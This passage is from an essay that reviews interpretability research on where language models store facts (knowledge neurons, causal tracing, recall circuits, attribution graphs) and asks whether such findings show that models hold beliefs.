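The patterns they give as examples are word endings, topics and types of phrase, not facts about particular things. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer as a whole favoured a token that none of its neurons favoured individually. These findings are good evidence that MLP neurons link patterns in the text to likely next words, but not that each fact has its own neuron. Researchers still use the key-value description, as in the title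 of the 2025 paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and tried to find the neurons that express individual facts. They used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. It has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each. For the triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every neuron at the position of the blank:

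$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

In this formula, $\bar{w}_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and *P* is the probability of the right answer when the researchers set the neuron to a fraction α of that activation. They raise the neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps, measure how steeply the probability changes at each step, and add up the results. With infinitely small steps, the total would be the probability at normal activation minus the probability at zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.55 with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.05.

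Some high-scoring neurons might help with the grammar of one prompt and have nothing to do with Ireland. To remove them, Dai and colleagues filled in templates from an existing dataset to produce an average of about nine prompts per fact. For each prompt, they listed the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, and they kept only neurons that were on most of the lists for a fact. The threshold was initially 70 per cent of the lists, but they adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. They ended up with an average of 4.13, which is little evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because they had tuned the procedure to give a number in that range.

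The overlap between facts is more informative. Across 27,738 facts, two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. So the neurons for Ireland's capital were mostly different from those for another country's capital, as the second premise requires.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. These are relative changes, so a fall of 29 per cent would take "Dublin" from 0.60 to about 0.43, and it could easily still be the top answer. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The fall is partly a result of how the fact's neurons were chosen, because the score picks out neurons whose removal lowers that probability.

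A test on new text avoids this problem. Dai and colleagues collected web pages that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and blanked out the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these texts, compared with 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject. The neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin the capital and much less to one calling it an iconic destination, so they were not simply responding to the two names. The comparison of averages is not quite fair, though, because the researchers blanked out random words in the subject-only texts, so the model often had to predict a different kind of word.

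Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reports very different results for the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. He used the same scoring method on 20 factual prompts and looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions in general, and that a high score shows that a neuron influences the answer, not that it stores the fact. He is right that influence and storage are different, but he tested only one layer on very few prompts, and he leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

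### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues asked which of a model's intermediate vectors, rather than which single neurons, matter most when it recalls a fact. Their main experiments used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on each prompt in three ways.

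1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise is large enough that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer. The model then computes everything after that point as usual.

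The total effect (TE) is how much probability the answer loses through the noise, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much of it the restored vector brings back:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean run and about 8.5 per cent in the corrupted run, a drop that Meng and colleagues report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring vectors near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, since the model is about to output the answer there. Unexpectedly, there was a second peak much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the single vector at that token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the drop.

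Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP outputs and the attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. To get these figures, they had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once, about a fifth of the network, because restoring a single MLP's output generally had a negligible effect.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector but held the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers no longer helped, while vectors from higher layers helped about as much as before. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs did not have this effect. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem necessary for recalling the fact. The researchers proposed that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that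 attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### What the peak locates

Restoring a vector can bring back the answer even if the vector doesn't contain it. The noise makes it unclear which subject the prompt is about, so the restored vector may only identify the subject as the Space Needle. A later component could then supply "Seattle".

The test with corrupted MLPs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The vectors from the lowest layers carried clean information about the subject's name, and that was not enough without the MLPs. But the MLPs might have been combining "Space" and "Needle" into one landmark, before anything retrieved its location. Some of the exceptions that Meng and colleagues reported fit this explanation. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", which is enough to suggest Microsoft. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric",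 the word "Electric" made no difference.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports causal tracing on 100 sentences whose subjects are a single token, such as "France". In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLPs still had the largest effects. But in every model tested, the token just after the subject mattered more than it did with longer names. The paper attributes this to information about a long name building up over its tokens and coming together at the last one. If so, the peak at the last subject token depends partly on how the model processes names.

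The peak is also an average over 1,000 facts. If facts about Seattle and France depend on the same range of layers, the layers don't distinguish one fact from another. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Anything specific to France would have to be in the weights within these layers, and causal tracing restores activations without examining the weights that produced them. So the method shows roughly where a model processes its subjects, but provides little support for the premise that each fact has its own part of the network.

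### Grammar in the same kinds of neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied both methods to grammar. English has "these horses" but not "this horses", and they used Dai and colleagues' scores to look for the neurons in BERT responsible for this choice. The same neuron turned up for every plural pair they tested, such as "these" or "those" with a plural noun. Setting it to zero also made plural words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several", less likely. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts, and the method localised them about as sharply as it localised facts.

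Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their most striking finding is that the method works equally well for grammar, but this doesn't show that MLPs don't store knowledge. MLPs could store both grammar and facts, as a notebook can, and most people would say that a speaker who uses "these" correctly knows something about English. The finding does show that the method can't distinguish facts from other regularities, so its success is not by itself evidence of knowledge.

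They also found that suppressing the neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2 per cent of the grammar examples. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the data. These results count against the claim that a few neurons contain the fact, but the model could still know it if its knowledge were spread over many more neurons.

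Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, not the rule about plurals. Meng and colleagues' ROME method rewrites a fact in an MLP's weights. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Anyone who came to believe that Rome was the capital would stop saying that Ottawa is. But the edit could be at fault, since it may have changed only part of what the model had stored.

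Causal tracing was not much more reliable. On grammatical prompts, Niu and colleagues could not distinguish separate early and late peaks, and they report that many traces for individual facts lack them too. They also cite work by Hase and colleagues that found discrepancies between what tracing locates and what editing changes. This evidence doesn't rule out knowledge in MLPs, but it shows that these methods can't establish it. Anyone who wants to read a belief from a few neurons therefore needs another reason to think they represent a fact rather than a habit of word choice.

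### Neurons that change with the question

Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a question share the neurons that express the fact, and they discarded the neurons that were not shared. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked the assumption in three models that continue text. They found the neurons for each wording separately, then calculated how many of them recurred:

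$$CS = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

If several wordings of a fact pick out 20 different neurons in total, and only two of these appear for more than one wording, the consistency score is 0.1. Chen and colleagues classed facts scoring below a threshold as inconsistent. To check that the results didn't depend on one way of finding neurons, they used Dai and colleagues' method and two others. In Meta's LLaMA3-8b model, 77 per cent of facts were inconsistent under all three methods.

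That percentage depends on the threshold, but the scores are low whatever the threshold. Inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b averaged 0.03, and even facts classed as consistent averaged less than 0.2. Chen and colleagues also tested erasing a fact by setting the weights of its neurons to zero. The table gives their results for inconsistent facts. The erasure scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the erasure carried over to other wordings. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means general damage.

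| Model | Facts all three methods class as inconsistent | Score after erasing one wording's neurons | Score after erasing every wording's neurons | Rise in perplexity after erasing every wording's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.60 | 202% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55% | 0.11 | 0.45 | 150% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording of a question barely affected the model's answers to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings worked better but seriously damaged the model. For these facts, the neurons seem to be tied to the wording of the question rather than to the fact itself. Chen and colleagues call this revised view query localisation. They add that attention helps to select the neurons. When they weakened the attention scores that were high for one wording, the neurons for that wording became less active, while those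 for other wordings barely changed.

Chen and colleagues present this as a repair of the knowledge-neuron account, and they criticize Niu and colleagues, among others, for pointing out its problems without looking for their causes. But the repaired account no longer ties each fact to a single set of neurons, which is what made the original attractive to anyone looking for beliefs. Someone who believes that Dublin is the capital of Ireland has one belief, however the question is worded, so a set of neurons involved in only one wording is a poor candidate for that belief.

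### Layers, and neurons for entities

Researchers still widely accept the broader finding that MLPs in the early and middle layers matter for recalling facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes the evidence that MLPs store facts as strong, and *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats the role of the middle layers as established and uses it to develop a method for making a model's output more accurate. The finding also extends to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early MLP peak at the last subject token in four models, though recall was more spread out in the two that were diffusion models.

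*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces factual recall to a broad region that includes attention as well as MLPs. In tests on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, no single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. MLP layers 1 to 8 together scored 0.781 on the paper's measure of recovery, and adding the attention of layer 0 raised the score to 0.943. The paper's interpretation is that what the early MLPs retrieve depends on what attention has already written at the subject's tokens.

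The best recent evidence for single neurons concerns entities, such as people, places or organisations. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts about different aspects of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", then looked for the neuron most strongly and steadily active at the end of the name. They tested 200 well-known entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer open model from Alibaba, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99 per cent of entities. The neuron for Barack Obama usually stayed the same when the researchers misspelled his name, and the one for Paris was similarly stable across languages. This suggests that the neurons respond to the entity rather than to a particular spelling.

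Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. But making a neuron's activation negative reverses its usual output, which is a stronger intervention than removing the neuron, so the result doesn't show that the model would lose these facts if the Obama neuron were removed.

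Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated one entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 1.8 per cent with either another entity's neuron or the average vector alone. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they admit could inflate the result, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The effects were weaker in the other models and clearest for famous entities.

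These neurons don't necessarily conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues. A model could identify Ireland with the same early neuron each time and then use different neurons to produce "Dublin", depending on the wording. But a neuron for Obama is specific to a person rather than a fact. The model uses it for questions about his spouse, birthplace and career, and it doesn't encode any claim about him that could be true or false. It corresponds to the subject of a fact triple, so the relation and object have to come from elsewhere in the network.

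## Facts carried by pathways through the network

To complete "The official language of France is" with "French", the network has to combine information about the subject, France, with information about the relation, "official language", and the two start out at different tokens. A neuron that responds to France would not be enough, because the model has stored many facts about France and only one of them completes the prompt. This suggests another way to defend the second premise. The route by which the network combines subject and relation might be specific to a fact, even if no single neuron or layer along it is.

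### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each model they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their main tool, attention knockout, stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a range of layers. Only attention moves information between tokens, so if the probability of the right answer drops sharply, the prediction depended on information that the last token received from those tokens in those layers.

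Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. In earlier layers, blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent. So the last token receives information about the relation before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the prompt.

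To find out what the subject's vector contains by then, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. At the last token of the subject's name, the share rose through the layers to nearly half. Setting the outputs of the early MLPs to zero at that token, ten layers at a time, reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Geva and colleagues call this build-up of related tokens enrichment, and conclude that the early MLPs do most of it. The measure is loose because it counts any associated word. GPT-2 XL's tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok".

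In the last stage, attention heads extract the answer from the enriched vector. For 68.2 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector. Extraction needs information from both the subject and the rest of the prompt, since blocking attention to either cut the 68.2 per cent to less than half.

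Geva and colleagues also found facts in the weights of attention heads, though most earlier work had looked for them in MLPs. In about 30 per cent of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39 per cent in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads contained such links, and some contained hundreds. The fact about French could therefore be stored partly in the MLPs that enrich "France" and partly in a head that converts the result into "French".

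Each of these stages handles more than one fact. Enrichment brings up much of what the model associates with France, information about the relation reaches the last token the same way for Japan, and one head can serve hundreds of subjects. Only the combination at the last token of this prompt is specific to France and its language. That combination exists only in activations, so it resembles a passing judgment at most, and a standing belief would still need something in the weights.

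### An attempt to decode the look-up

The early MLPs are an obvious place to look for it. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out how these layers look up facts stored in superposition, with each fact spread over many neurons. They chose a narrow task, naming the sport that an athlete plays.

They reduced the look-up to five MLP layers from a pretrained language model. The input is the sum of the vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name, and a simple linear test can read the athlete's sport from the output vector. These five layers gave the right sport for 86 per cent of the athletes in a filtered set. The researchers ruled out some simple hypotheses about how the look-up worked, but judged that they had mostly failed in their more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering it.

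There may be few intermediate steps to find between the input and the output. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" indicates basketball, so a network has to memorise the pair. If it memorises thousands of pairs in the same weights, there may be no group of weights for Jordan alone. Better methods might still separate the facts, but the failure shows that researchers can locate a look-up and confirm that it works without being able to say which part of it concerns a particular athlete. The argument's first premise could therefore be true of a fact even if researchers couldn't establish the second.

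### Answers that add up

In the three-stage account, the model selects only the requested attribute when it processes the last token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in the open model Pythia-2.8b. They used 106 prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so multiplying that output by the unembedding matrix shows how much the component directly raises or lowers each possible answer. They also divided each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

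In a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads, called subject heads, draw almost entirely on "The Colosseum". They raise the scores of "Italy" or other words connected with the building, whatever the prompt asks about it. One such head raises the score of "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads draw on "country" and raise the scores of many country names, without raising the correct one noticeably more than the rest. The MLPs at the last token have much the same effect as relation heads. Mixed heads combine the roles of subject and relation heads.

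A small example with invented numbers shows how these contributions can produce the right answer. Suppose that the subject heads add 2.5 to the score of "Rome", 2 to "Italy" and nothing to "Spain", while the relation heads add 2.5 to "Spain", 2 to "Italy" and nothing to "Rome". If these were the only three candidates, either group alone would rank "Italy" second, with a probability of about 36 per cent. Together they give "Italy" a score of 4 and the other two words 2.5 each, raising the probability of "Italy" to about 69 per cent. The real model shows signs of the same process, since its top three answers to the Colosseum prompt are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome", in that order.

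Chughtai and colleagues compare this with a system that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The system adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, adds 1 more if it is divisible by 3, and always gives "no" a score of 1.5. "Yes" therefore wins for 12, where it scores 2, but loses for 8 or 9, where it scores 1. The system gives the right answer for every number, although no single part of it tests for divisibility by 6.

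If a language model recalls facts in this way, it can reliably answer "Italy" even if no single part of it represents the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy. Half of the sum concerns the Colosseum and half concerns countries. One could reasonably say that the whole sum represents this fact, but then the belief shares its parts with every other fact about the Colosseum and every other fact about countries. The comparison with 6 is also too simple for some heads, because several of the subject heads raise the right country well above the others without help from the relation heads.

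Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their head types are somewhat arbitrary, and they did not measure how much each type matters. They found similar heads in a few other models, but preliminary results suggest that the relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Circuits for 14 kinds of knowledge

Yao and colleagues ran the ACDC algorithm on GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large and then examined the connections it left, rather than starting from types of component. They also did preliminary experiments on TinyLLaMA, a small model with the same design as Meta's LLaMA models. They scored each connection by how much zero-ablating it lowered the log probability of the right answer, with a threshold between 0.005 and 0.02 depending on the kind of knowledge. Finding the circuit for one kind of knowledge in GPT-2 Medium took a day or two of computing, so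 the method would be hard to use on much larger models.

For each kind of knowledge, they used one set of examples to build the circuit and an equally large set to test it. They then ran the circuit with the rest of the network disabled and measured how often the right answer was among the ten most probable tokens:

$$\text{Hit@10} = \frac{\text{prompts with the right answer in the top ten}}{\text{all prompts}}$$

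The table gives their results for GPT-2 Medium. In nearly every case, they built the circuit only from examples that the full model got right on this measure, so the full model's scores on those examples are nearly all 1.00.

| Knowledge | Edges | Model, building set | Circuit, building set | Model, held-out set | Circuit, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective antonym | 573 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
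| First letter of word | 432 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Last letter of word | 230 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Object superclass | 102 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Fruit inside colour | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Work location | 422 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
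| Person's native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Name and religion | 423 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Occupation and age | 413 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Occupation and gender | 226 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Name and birthplace | 276 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Average | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits contain less than 10 per cent of the network's graph and keep over 70 per cent of its performance on the examples used to build them. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on the held-out examples, so the algorithm is clearly finding connections that matter. These figures are averages, though, and individual circuits vary widely. The circuit for the colour inside a fruit scored only 0.20 on the examples used to build it, so it can hardly be how the model recalls those colours. On held-out examples, the circuits did better than the full model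 for five kinds of knowledge, worse for four and the same for the other five.

Hit@10 is also generous when a question has only a few plausible answers, because a circuit can score well by listing them. A circuit that gave the same ten widely spoken languages for every country would get many countries right without using any information about them. Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads produce lists of this kind. Comparison with random circuits can't rule out this explanation, because random circuits don't produce languages at all. A better control would be to keep the circuit, change the country, and check how much the ranking of languages changes.

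### The heads behind "French"

Yao and colleagues also examined individual facts, including the official language of France. In GPT-2 Medium, "French" ranks first after the MLP in layer 17. Two of the heads that feed this MLP are in layer 14. One attends to the words that express the relation, and its output favours words like "language". The other, which the researchers call a mover head, attends to "France" and carries information from there to the last token.

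Some earlier researchers had proposed that a mover head copies "France" to the end of the prompt, where an MLP converts it into "French". Yao and colleagues found that the mover head's output already contains "French", while "France" has almost no probability at the last token. This fits Geva and colleagues' view that attention extracts the answer, but Geva and colleagues place extraction in the later layers, whereas Yao and colleagues see the answer building up from early on. In TinyLLaMA, the answer builds up sharply within a few layers, and fewer heads have recognisable roles.

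Ablation supports the division of labour between the heads. Without the mover head, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" became more likely, so the model was still producing languages but no longer matched them to the country. When the relation head was removed instead, "a" and "that" became more likely.

Circuits for different facts can share parts. One relation head in layer 7 appears in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies. A head in layer 21 appears in the circuits for a country's language, the country a city is in, and the birthplace a name suggests. Yao and colleagues think such heads may handle topics rather than particular tasks.

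### A circuit for a relation

Yao and colleagues build each circuit from a whole relation, although their definition suggests using one triple. This tends to leave out whatever is specific to one fact. Suppose they score each connection by its average effect over twelve countries, and removing one connection lowers the log probability of "French" by 0.1 for France but changes nothing for the other eleven. The connection's average effect is about 0.008, so the algorithm removes it at a threshold of 0.01. The connections that remain are mostly those that help with many countries.

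The components are also too coarse to distinguish countries. Each node in these graphs is a whole attention head or MLP layer. The MLP in layer 17 may contain separate weights for France and Japan, but it is a single node in the circuit for both. Listing the 329 connections in the language circuit therefore doesn't show what the model has stored about either country.

The held-out results support this reading. On countries not used to build it, the language circuit had the right answer in its top ten 75 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that Yao and colleagues found something general, whereas a circuit for the fact that French is the language of France should be useless for Japan. The better a circuit works on new examples, the less it supports the second premise. It would also be odd to call a general procedure for answering questions about languages a belief, since it is neither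 true nor false.

A defender of the argument could build a separate circuit for each triple, as the definition suggests, and keep only the connections that France's circuit doesn't share with Japan's. This would be a fairer test, but the reuse of heads suggests that few such connections might remain. The difference between the two countries would then have to be in the weights inside the shared components, which is where Nanda and colleagues got stuck.

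The circuit for a question can also change with the rest of the prompt. Yao and colleagues studied questions that the model got wrong until they added a worked example, such as "The comparative form of small is smaller". New attention heads then appeared in the circuit, and these attended to the example. Removing them roughly halved the model's performance on comparatives, from 62 to 33, while removing random heads lowered it only to 58.

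Models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A", a problem called the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a head that attends to A and extracts B works only in that direction, so strengthening it doesn't help the model get from B to A. They describe their evidence as indirect. Yao and colleagues studied facts about superheroes that a model could recall in both directions, and found that the two circuits shared about 70 per cent of their nodes, including the same mover heads. But two circuits can use different weights inside the same head, so the results are compatible with the model storing the fact twice. A person who knows who Batman is, by contrast, has one belief and can use it to answer questions in either direction.

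### Answers that the full model does not give

The full model ranked the right language in its top ten for only 16 per cent of the held-out countries, compared with 75 per cent for the circuit. The dataset covers 24 countries, so if half were held out, these figures would mean two and nine countries out of twelve. When the task was to name a landmark's country, the score rose from 0.16 for the full model to 0.36 for the circuit. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit contains the relevant knowledge and that noise from the rest of the network normally hides it.

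If they are right, someone who reads beliefs from circuits would have to say that GPT-2 Medium believes things it doesn't output when prompted. That is not absurd, because people also sometimes can't recall names they know. But it makes the first premise less useful, since it concerns what happens when the model recalls a fact, and here the model doesn't.

The circuit might also score higher without having any more information about the country. The full model may give high probabilities to words like "a" and "the", which are grammatical continuations but push the right language out of the top ten. A circuit made mainly of parts that deal with languages would favour languages over such words, which would raise its score. The full model's scores of 0.16 and 0.00 on some countries are also hard to reconcile with the appendix, where Yao and colleagues count the same model, GPT-2 Medium, as having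 the right answer in its top ten for the languages and capitals of all 24 countries.

One of their case studies gives more direct evidence that a fact can get lost on the way to the output. GPT-2 completes "The official currency of Malaysia is called" with "Malaysian". Both "Malaysian" and the right answer, "Ringgit", had built up in the residual stream before layer 15, but then a mover head extracted "Malaysian". "Ringgit" later rose in the ranking again, but not enough. The right answer was present without any ablation, so the explanation about grammatical words doesn't apply here.

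### From Dallas to Austin

Each of these tests involves only one fact. A belief should also be useful for reaching further conclusions, and Lindsey and colleagues tested something close to this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

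The attribution graph contains two routes to "Austin". In the first, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-name features together promote "Austin". The second route is a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The changed answers are the best evidence for the graph, because the researchers' method of intervening guarantees that some of the effects on intermediate features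 will match it.

The researchers then tried replacing the state. They identified the model's features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for places that are not American states could also change the answer, but the researchers had to activate some more strongly.

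This is better evidence of content than a circuit that produces a single word. The model can apply the same step, finding a capital, to whichever state is active, so the Texas features seem to represent Texas in a way that the rest of the network can use. But they represent a place rather than a proposition. The closest thing in the graph to "Dallas is in Texas" is the connection from the Dallas features to the Texas features, which doesn't specify how the two are related. It could exist because Dallas is in Texas, or because the two names often occur together in text. One test would be whether the connection still operates when the question has nothing to do with location. Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads, which raise "basketball" even when the question is about Jordan's country, suggest that it might still operate.

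Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, interpret such connections more generously. They propose that a model has "state-of-the-world understanding" when it has learned factual connections between its features. They think a model's statement that Michael Jordan is a basketball player can reflect an internal link between the concepts of Jordan and a basketball player, as well as the probability of the words. They are right that such a link is more than a memorised sentence, since it works for many wordings. It is harder to say whether the link amounts to a belief, because a link between Jordan and basketball could equally mean that he plays the game, owns a team or wrote a book about basketball. Beckmann and Queloz themselves think the understanding they describe is radically different from the human kind, partly because models often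 run several mechanisms in parallel, as in the Dallas example.

Smaller models may rely on the shortcut alone. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA questions that seem to need two steps, such as one asking for the official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler, a French fashion designer. They then deleted the words for the first step, so that the question asked for the official currency of Thierry Mugler. The models still gave the right answer, apparently because they combined the name with "currency" and made little use of the grammar in between. The problem was much smaller in an aligned model, meaning one with further training in how to respond to users. A right answer to a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that a model took two steps. Showing that it did requires a test like Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California.

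### Features for familiar names

People can often tell whether they know something before they recall it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that play a similar role and help determine whether it answers a question. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds with an apology for not finding a record of him. Outside the user-assistant conversation format, the same model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is unfamiliar to the model in both cases, so the difference must come from how it handles a question it can't answer.

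Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of features that represent being unable to answer. In a conversation with a user, these features are active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer.

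Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". Other results fit the account less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be very strong to have any interesting effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

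The familiar-name and known-answer features track whether a person is familiar better than they track whether the model has stored the fact that the user wants. For example, when a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of these features were active, though less so than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough led the model to refuse. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and answered on that basis, without being able to recall the title of any of his papers.

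This makes it harder to say where the circuit for a fact ends. Suppressing the known-answer features can remove the answer "Basketball", so by the usual test of intervention they belong to the circuit for Jordan's sport. But they contain nothing about basketball, and the model also uses them for other familiar people. Including them makes the circuit less specific to Jordan, but without them it doesn't explain why the model answers.

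## What removing or isolating a circuit proves

The argument's third premise is that interventions on the network show that the model uses the circuit. Researchers usually test this by ablating the circuit and checking whether the answer disappears, or by ablating the rest of the network and checking whether the answer remains. But saying that a model uses a circuit to produce "French" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment.

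| Claim | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is necessary | Ablate the circuit and leave the rest running | The model stops answering "French" |
| The circuit is sufficient | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The model still answers "French" |
| The circuit is specific | Ablate the circuit and test other facts and tasks | The model still answers "Japanese" for Japan |
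| The model normally uses the circuit | Measure what each part contributes in an undamaged run | Most of the support for "French" comes from the circuit |

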